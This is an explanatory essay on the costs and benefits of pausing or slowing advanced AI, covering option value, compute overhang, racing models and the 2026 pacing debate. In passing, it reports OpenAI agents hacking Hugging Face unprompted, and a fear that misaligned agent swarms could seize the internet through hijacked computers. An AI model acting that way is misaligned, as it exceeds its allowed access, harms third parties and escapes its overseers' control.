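# The costs of delaying advanced AI: compute overhang, racing and lost value

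## The case for waiting, and how waiting can have a price

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have repeatedly asked AI companies to slow down or stop. They fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Much of their argument is that nobody could undo such a catastrophe, whereas a society that had waited needlessly could resume development later. Their opponents reply that waiting also does damage, some of it just as permanent.

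The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its more than 31,000 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. No such pause followed, but much of the 2023 argument about delay started from this letter.

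*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that support them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) cites a doubling of training compute about every six months since the early 2010s. A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches or exceeds roughly human ability. *Takeoff* is the passage from the first AI of about human ability to far more capable AI. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes days to months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, expects that at full speed it would take about a year and a half to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats the top human experts at virtually all mental work, which is between slow and fast.

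### Option value and the irreversibility effect

The idea that waiting has a value of its own comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when its value is still uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proves that a planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average will make the irreversible choice too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

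The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a simple version of the case for waiting. A government can clear a forest for farmland now or keep it for the moment. It knows what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest holds something precious, such as valuable genetic information. In the chapter's numbers, keeping the forest through two periods is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not, while keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. A government that commits today to keeping the forest for good will end up with 320 or 60. A government that waits and finds out will end up with 320 or 140, because it can clear the forest if it holds nothing precious. A government that clears the forest today gives up any chance of the 320.

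An ordinary cost-benefit study compares clearing now with never clearing, so it misses the best course, which is to wait and decide later. The chapter calls the gain from waiting *quasi-option value*. Writers on AI mostly use the term *option value* for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The *irreversibility effect* is the principle that someone who expects to learn more before the next decision should for now favour the option that leaves the most choices open later. Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the action. Later economists found exceptions where the choice is a matter of degree and benefits are not proportional to the action. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the real exceptions are special cases and probably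 unimportant in practice.

The theorem is fairly sound, but its conditions don't always hold. According to the OECD chapter, these are uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. If nothing can reduce the uncertainty, delay gains nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Acting and waiting can also both have irreversible effects. A country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, as the OECD chapter notes, but the planet keeps warming while the country waits for better science, and nobody can reverse that either.

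### The argument applied to AI

In the months after the open letter, Acemoglu and Lensman applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a powerful new technology can spread through an economy sector by sector. It may prove harmful, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to drop it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the lower the estimated chance that one is coming. The best path is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only once society is fairly sure that it is safe.

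They also found, counterintuitively, that a technology that promises faster growth should generally spread more slowly if it could do great damage. This is because a more powerful technology can do more damage, and a short delay loses little when the benefits are growing almost as fast as people discount the future.

In an invented example, a technology yields 200 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, with a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Its developer can launch now, or wait a year, giving up 10 in benefit, and learn whether it is safe before deciding.

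| Course | If safe | If unsafe | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 200 | −1,000 | 80 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, launch only if safe | 190 | 0 | 171 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, launch anyway | 190 | −1,000 | 71 |

Waiting more than doubles the value of the project, from 80 to 171, and the whole gain comes from the option not to launch. If the tests catch only a share *d* of unsafe systems and never fail a safe one, waiting is worth 71 + 100*d*. That is better than launching now as long as *d* is above 9%. The precautionary argument is strongest in cases like this, where the possible loss is so large that even a poor test justifies a year of delay.

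Waiting is worth less if a careless rival might launch in the meantime. The rival's version is unsafe 30% of the time, so its launch is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 1,000, or minus 160. If the rival launches during the year of waiting with probability *q*, the value of waiting falls to 171(1 − *q*) − 160*q*, or 171 − 331*q*, which is below 80 once *q* exceeds about 27%. If tests catch only half of the unsafe systems, that threshold falls to about 15%.

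Even if 1,000 is far too small a number for human extinction, raising it hardly changes the limit on *q*, which never exceeds one third however large the loss. Either choice can now lead to the catastrophe, so when the loss is very large, only the ratio of the two risks, 10% against 30%, still matters. The disaster's irreversibility is therefore no longer a decisive reason to wait once somebody else can cause the same disaster.

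However, waiting can be the worse choice in this example largely because the rival is less careful than the developer. If the rival's version were as safe as the developer's, a launch by the rival would also be worth 80, and waiting would never be worse. The example also assumes that launching first keeps the rival from launching at all. If the rival would launch anyway, hurrying adds the developer's own danger without reducing the rival's.

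### Whether the wait teaches anything

Waiting is worthwhile only if the option is still available afterwards and the wait produces knowledge. Economists disagree about whether a pause on AI would produce any.

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, mostly for simplicity, as they admit, that news about harm arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that regulators discover harms only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. For example, suppose the technology has a benefit of 1 per period, a 40% chance of being bad, a harm of 3 if it is bad, and a second period that counts for 90% of the first. Full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but it reveals whether the technology is bad. Use then continues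 only if the technology is good, and the 60% chance of that adds 0.54. Full use is therefore worth 0.34 overall, while waiting is worth 0 because regulators learn nothing from it.

That calculation depends on being able to stop. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that there is again a reason for caution, and that a partial rollout is best over a middle range of beliefs. He also considers fairly ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can suffer, notice and correct. The argument in its simple form fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. The more modest claim that remains is that weaker systems give warnings about stronger ones, and that researchers need the weaker systems to see those warnings.

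Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by doing. They favour a cap on how far a technology may advance in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Limiting progress now preserves the option of halting later, while allowing some progress lets people keep learning from it. In June 2026, they judged the 2023 letter premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. This is evidence against a pause in the spring of 2023, but much weaker evidence against a later one, because the signatories' worst fears concerned systems well beyond any yet in use.

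Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan uses a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements to ask whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. The most capable model in the scenario initially poses about 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows. A laboratory that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve that risk once and about 17 months to bring it under the ceiling. It has at most 30 months, which is the 18 that full-speed development would take plus a year of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

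### What the wait can cost, and for which kind of pause

In the invented example, a year's delay meant a loss of 10. Critics of a pause think the actual loss could be much larger, for three reasons. Chips and methods may keep improving during a pause, so that AI capability rises faster once it ends, a problem called *compute overhang*. A developer or country that pauses may lose its lead to others who take less care. And in the meantime, people die whom advanced AI might have saved, and others go without its benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who puts off a dangerous operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon, while the disease progresses.

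How much each downside of delay matters depends on the kind of pause. A company can choose to stop, or a country can stop its companies by law. Either pause is *unilateral*, and developers elsewhere carry on. An *international* pause needs an agreement among states. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, such an agreement would have to specify what it permits and forbids, provide for checks, and settle how to deal with violations. States might have to monitor and restrict advanced chips, limit the publication of better algorithms, and steer leading researchers into safer work. In the terms of the example, such a treaty is an attempt to bring *q* close to zero, whereas a company that stops alone has no such control over its rivals.

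Pauses also differ in what they stop. The 2023 signatories asked for a halt to training above a threshold, but not to chip production or the use of existing models. Gan distinguishes the risk of moving to a stronger model, which a training pause removes while it lasts, from the risk of keeping today's models in use, which builds up month by month and continues during the pause.

How a lab uses its compute during a pause also matters. One of the rules Gan compares is a pause in which all compute goes to serving customers and none to research, not even safety research, so the lab learns very little from the wait. In another version, the freed compute goes to safety work.

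A halt to *chips and data centres* acts earlier, on the hardware that all later training depends on. A halt to *deployment* comes after developers have built the system but before they release it for general use. Bostrom treats this as a separate decision from slowing development, and expects researchers to learn fastest at this stage because they can examine the finished system instead of guessing at it from weaker ones.

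The objections do not apply equally to every kind of delay. An overhang builds up only if chips accumulate, so a halt that covered chip production would avoid most of it. A rival can take the lead only if it is outside the agreement or cheats on it. The deaths and lost benefits from waiting depend only on how long the delay lasts.

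## Compute overhang: OpenAI's 2023 plan and Nora Belrose's case against a pause

In February 2023, a few weeks before the open letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described how the company planned to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, he wrote that OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one and expected a slower takeoff to be easier to make safe. He considered four possible futures, in which timelines are short or long and takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because developers would find it easier to coordinate and partly because there would be less of a compute overhang.

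If that is right, building AGI early can be a safety measure, and a pause can be dangerous even if every developer joins it.

### Two kinds of overhang

People use the word "overhang" for two situations. One is the build-up of cheaper chips during a pause on training. The other can occur without a pause, when the world already has enough chips for a far more capable AI but needs a better algorithm to use them well.

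The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed that OpenAI had the algorithmic kind of argument in mind. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle, and a later one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to. The more time passes between the two, the more researchers can learn from the weaker one. If they have found most of the good algorithms by the time the weaker AI arrives, further progress depends mainly on buying bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they haven't, the weaker AI might find those algorithms itself and improve quickly on the computers it already has. It would therefore be safer to do the research on algorithms now.

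Alexander was sceptical because the plan works only if companies that hurry now become careful later, when the stakes and profits are higher. He also pointed out that a company that really wanted a gradual transition would release one system, wait until society had adapted, and then release the next.

The argument that an early AGI leaves little overhang also assumes that training it takes nearly all the compute anyone can assemble. If it takes much less, its developers can scale it up at once, however early it arrives. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht says he thinks AI has been fortunate so far, because researchers found the necessary methods about as early as they could have and each advance has needed almost all the hardware available. He concludes that there is little or no overhang today. That fits OpenAI's preference for an early start, but it doesn't show that a pause now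 would create a large overhang.

### Belrose on what researchers can learn during a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case that a pause would create a compute overhang. In her September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely, push work towards less careful developers and countries, and worsen alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

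Belrose thinks alignment research depends on trial and error. Researchers try an idea on a real system, see what goes wrong and fix it, so a cap at the level of GPT-4 would leave them testing ideas on models that were already fairly easy to align. As evidence, she pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and mostly wrote theory or ran small experiments. She thought this work achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. The methods that turned language models into helpful assistants came later, from work on the models.

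The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had almost nothing to experiment on, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. Alignment researchers told Alexander that year that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier but no longer did. Belrose's point is stronger if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in systems above the cap. Bostrom similarly expects safety work to speed up once the real system exists.

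Belrose also expected AI to be easier to align than people or animals, because developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), researchers still sounded hopeful a few months before August 2026, but a string of incidents ended their optimism, above all a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These incidents weaken her assumption that carrying on would be fairly safe. They do less damage to her claim about research, since researchers got these warnings from models much stronger than GPT-4.

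### The size of the jump

Belrose expected governments to pause training but not chip development, because chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a 20-year pause. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, developers could immediately use the whole gain to train new models. Belrose thought governments could reduce the danger by lifting the ban gradually, but doubted that politics would allow a careful schedule.

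Compute overhang is an argument against a pause only if chips keep improving at their usual pace during the ban, the ban ends suddenly, and developers can quickly turn the extra compute into more capable AI. The harm from the resulting jump in capabilities must also outweigh the benefit of the extra years of preparation.

AI developers routinely increase training compute 16-fold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 16-fold increase takes about 21 months. At fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it takes two years. Belrose's rate for chips is now too low, because chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Ten years of that growth would give a 54-fold gain, but training compute grows that much in about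 two and a half years at the fivefold rate.

Besides cheaper chips, an overhang could also come from companies continuing to buy more chips during the pause and from researchers finding algorithms that need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a two- to sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of four- to eightfold for two families of Llama models, though some of the margins of error include no gain.

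The table below applies these rates to a two-year halt on larger training runs. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the stock of chips grows as fast as sales. Without a pause, training compute and algorithms together would then improve 15-fold a year.

| What continues during the two years | Gain available at the end | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper, but spending on them stays flat | 2.2-fold | 3.5 months |
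| The stock of chips keeps growing | 6-fold | 8 months |
| The stock of chips and algorithms both keep growing | 56-fold | 18 months |
| Everything, because there is no pause | 225-fold | 24 months |

Belrose's hardware figures therefore understate the possible overhang. If chip purchases and algorithmic research both continued during the pause, developers could recover about three quarters of the lost progress soon after it ended, and that share hardly changes if algorithms improve twofold or sixfold a year instead. Even after this jump, AI would be no more capable than it would have been without a pause, but the danger is that two years of change might arrive within a few months.

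### Whether chips and algorithms would keep improving

A pause would probably slow both. The pseudonymous blogger RobertM argues in *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (August 2023) that a halt to large training runs would reduce demand for almost everything AI progress needs. Companies would invest less in chip design, factories and supporting infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work also has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't make up for all the lost years at once.

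How much demand would fall depends on who buys the chips. Companies use them to run existing models as well as to train new ones, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories. Chipmakers would therefore keep many of their customers during a pause on training alone, at least if it was short. When the pause ended, the top laboratories could also try to buy or rent some of the compute that others had been using.

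Algorithmic progress may depend more on large training runs than it seems to. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports efficiency gains of about eightfold at small scale, compared with an estimated 3,360-fold at the scale of leading models in 2023. Most of the larger gain came from the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A cap on training would make such improvements harder to notice and test, but some of the gains might only be delayed until developers could train larger models again.

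### The search for precedents

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched a database with 135 entries on cost and production, along with 21 case studies of technological progress. He was looking for the same pattern, in which something external, such as a war or a law, halts a technology while its main input keeps improving, and the technology then catches up rapidly.

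The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. In between, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them from the late 1950s. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite get back to the pre-war trend before another pause followed. Optical cables showed a clearer burst of catch-up growth, but a technical problem caused that delay, rather than an outside event.

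Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources), and strict guidelines followed. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return when it ends. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, that input will improve more slowly too. This last reason applies strongly to AI chips but hardly at all to jet engines, because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the jet engine market.

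A reader of the AI Impacts study replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection, and the land speed record supports it, since faster cars mainly needed better engines. But land speed racing was too small a field to affect the supply of engines, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen to chips if their most important customers had to stop training larger models.

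The search is moderate evidence against a large jump. Heninger looked at several hundred graphs, but he doesn't report how many contained a pause imposed from outside, which may be only a handful.

### Whether a jump would cancel the benefit of waiting

Zach Stein-Perlman left the matter more open in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). He did not know whether a laboratory that resumed larger training runs would catch up with the old trend or continue at its old pace from where it had stopped. One way to approach this is to ask whether a model of GPT-4's size would have been much weaker if trained in 2018. If so, chips alone can't produce a jump. Full catch-up is also less likely because laboratories learn from each training run how to do the next one, and use the income from one model to pay for its successor.

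Stein-Perlman also asked whether a restriction would end suddenly, how AI progress feeds back into itself, and how bad a delayed but rapid advance would be. On the last question, he thought time was most valuable late in AI development, when researchers have powerful models to work with and know better what the dangerous ones will look like. He advised anyone designing a cap to plan what comes after it, such as raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits.

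The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough estimate of this trade-off. It assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not developers pause, and that the speed of AI research doubles every year as a result. If every developer paused for a year just before takeoff began, takeoff would take about 11 months instead of 18. The most capable systems would then arrive about 23 months after the start of the pause, only about five months later than without it.

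That is a real loss, but it doesn't make the pause harmful. Safety researchers would gain 12 months before takeoff and lose about seven during it. They would gain overall unless a month of research during the pause was worth less than about 56% of a month during takeoff. Belrose would presumably put the value below that threshold, and the researchers who spoke to Alexander might put it above, but nobody has measured it. The calculation is also fairly favorable to her case, because it assumes that a pause would not slow the growth of compute at all.

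RobertM complains that people who raise the overhang argument rarely say whether they think overhang makes a pause harmful or only less useful. On these numbers, it makes a pause much less useful. To show that a pause is harmful, proponents of the argument would have to argue that researchers learn very little from existing models, or that a rapid takeoff is dangerous in ways that better preparation can't offset.

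Developers could also use an overhang for safety instead of speed. In the scenario Gan uses for his work on risk ceilings, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It could put the rest into safety research. But competition would push laboratories to use the extra compute for faster progress, so a regulator would probably have to keep some limit in place after the pause.

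### Fewer chips

Both kinds of overhang would be smaller if the world had fewer chips, which makes OpenAI's later conduct hard to reconcile with Altman's argument. In February 2024, a year after the essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion from investors to expand chip production. By 2025, OpenAI had arranged compute deals worth as much as $1.5 trillion. A larger stock of chips means a larger jump in capabilities whenever somebody finds a much better algorithm, even if the chips go straight into use and don't pile up idle. OpenAI had itself suggested in 2023 that leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute. This doesn't refute the overhang argument, but it suggests that OpenAI did not let the argument limit its plans.

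A pause can also cover hardware. Stein-Perlman notes that overhang is no objection to policies that make compute more expensive, such as a halt to building data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced such a bill. The draft of Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI product safety, workers' share of the gains, and data centres' effects on electricity bills and the environment. One of those laws would have to state that it ends the moratorium. The bill would also forbid the export of chips for AI use to countries without comparable laws.

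The ban on upgrades would stop companies from putting better chips into existing American data centres. Lifting the moratorium would not immediately release a large amount of compute, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. But the bill does not limit training, so laboratories could keep improving their algorithms and training new models in the data centres they already have. The bill would therefore do more to prevent a build-up of chips than to prevent a sudden advance in methods.

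When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, Daly reported for the Associated Press in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. The idea has since gained support. After the midterm elections in November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for one, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Much of the public anger is about electricity costs and environmental damage, not takeoff. Leicht fears that such a coalition would pass the popular construction ban and drop the export controls. Even with those controls, he argues, companies could gather existing chips in other countries, and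 the supply chain could eventually move there too.

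## Racing by less careful developers: the 2026 dispute over slowing down

Compute overhang could be a problem even if every developer paused, but Belrose's other main objection is that some developers wouldn't. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out, because each could gain so much by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. AI would then keep improving in those countries, only somewhat more slowly.

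She expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries and use computing power abroad to avoid notice. The researchers who cared least about safety would join companies outside the pause, and with remote work they might not have to move. Governments outside the pause would invest more in the hope of getting ahead. Safety researchers inside it might need official approval for their work, in case it also made AI more capable.

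Belrose did not quantify any of this, and some of it seems less likely now. Leading models take so much compute to train that a hidden laboratory would struggle to match even the last legal ones. A country with its own AI industry is a more serious problem, and the debate in 2026 is mostly about China.

### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

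Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D* and has safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth about *s* − *D* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = *D*/*e*, and the second team then gains nothing by cutting corners. The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

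With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 brings the chance of disaster back to 20%, even with the smaller lead.

A leader that sits idle while others catch up therefore makes the race more dangerous, but an agreement that makes the teams less hostile can offset this. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Their model doesn't include time, so it can't show how long a pause should last, but it does show that a lead is useful because the leader can use it to work on safety.

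The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with an enmity of 1, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

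More teams in a race usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when no developer knows how any of them is doing, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This complicates a slowdown, because outsiders can check it only if developers share information with them. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also hinder the trust an agreement needs.

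The model's biggest assumption is that whoever finishes first wins everything. If several developers end up with similarly powerful AI, losing a few months matters less.

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, asked for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had started to help build its own successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

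He still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers had little to learn from them. But he believes an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

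Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, adds proposals for legislation. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that the man asking everyone to slow down is currently winning the race. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A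 hotline may help to build trust, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

"Pacing" can mean quite different things. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because governments could adjust the speed as they went, but he complains that nobody has settled how it would work.

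In its first attempt at slowing down, Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but a quarter or less of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. Anthropic's most pressing competition therefore comes from other American companies, and a US law could slow them all at once.

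The delay may have shortened Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, because its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

He is more enthusiastic about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period, which would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the policy stayed in place throughout takeoff. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group expects that to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

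### Whether the US can afford it

How much of a slowdown the US can risk depends on how far behind China is. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that slowing down for a month or so wouldn't endanger the American lead. A commenter in the same thread measures that lead using Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first model to beat that score, on 23 April. That puts China about six months behind, at least in released models.

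In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this is the wrong lead to worry about, because the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. By pacing he means running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while companies continue to deploy AI.

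A leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the US laboratory is about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. On those figures, it could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with about 29% of its own compute. With 57%, or twice what the Chinese laboratory has, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the other 43% for safety and security.

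Parrack also doubts that racing protects the American lead. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he says the laboratories are not on track to withstand spying by a state, so China could steal much of that lead overnight. A slower pace would leave time to fix this. Going slower might not take longer overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

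Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies couldn't. If four US companies shared the country's compute equally and China put all of its own into one project, each company would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. At Parrack's rate, each company's speed advantage would then fall to a factor of about 1.5.

Export controls might also fail. If China doubled its stock of chips, the American advantage would drop from nine times to four and a half times. Finally, Parrack worries that the US might misjudge the gap and fall behind by accident. This worry is the hardest to dismiss because his figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable AI on both sides. If China's models became better at AI research, they could make up for some of the missing chips.

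According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei gives a similar answer to worries about China. Amodei says the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he backs three bills on export controls. The US lead in compute is a fairly good reason to think the US could lose some months and stay ahead. It is much weaker support for a slowdown of many years, because China could build more of its own chips in that time.

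Lifland thinks it would take researchers many years to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the work. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown probably needs an international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

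### Stopping alone, and starting again

Scott Alexander made the opposite case in "Against SURA", an autumn 2026 essay. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously must stop, and their employees must quit, whether or not anyone else does. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his complaint that this view leaves no plan for what happens if the race continues.

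Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). But he expects no treaty. In that case, he argues, the careful companies would need to be far enough ahead to stop near the dangerous point, put everything into safety and release their AI just before the others caught up. If they stopped now, they would have no lead left by then.

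The more careful developers may not have much of a lead anyway. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's plan is effectively the same as open nationalism about AI, because in both cases people who are sure they are the good side rush to build something dangerous before the bad side does. Their rivals can reason the same way. In the racing model, a leader that doubled its lead but also doubled its rival's enmity would be no safer.

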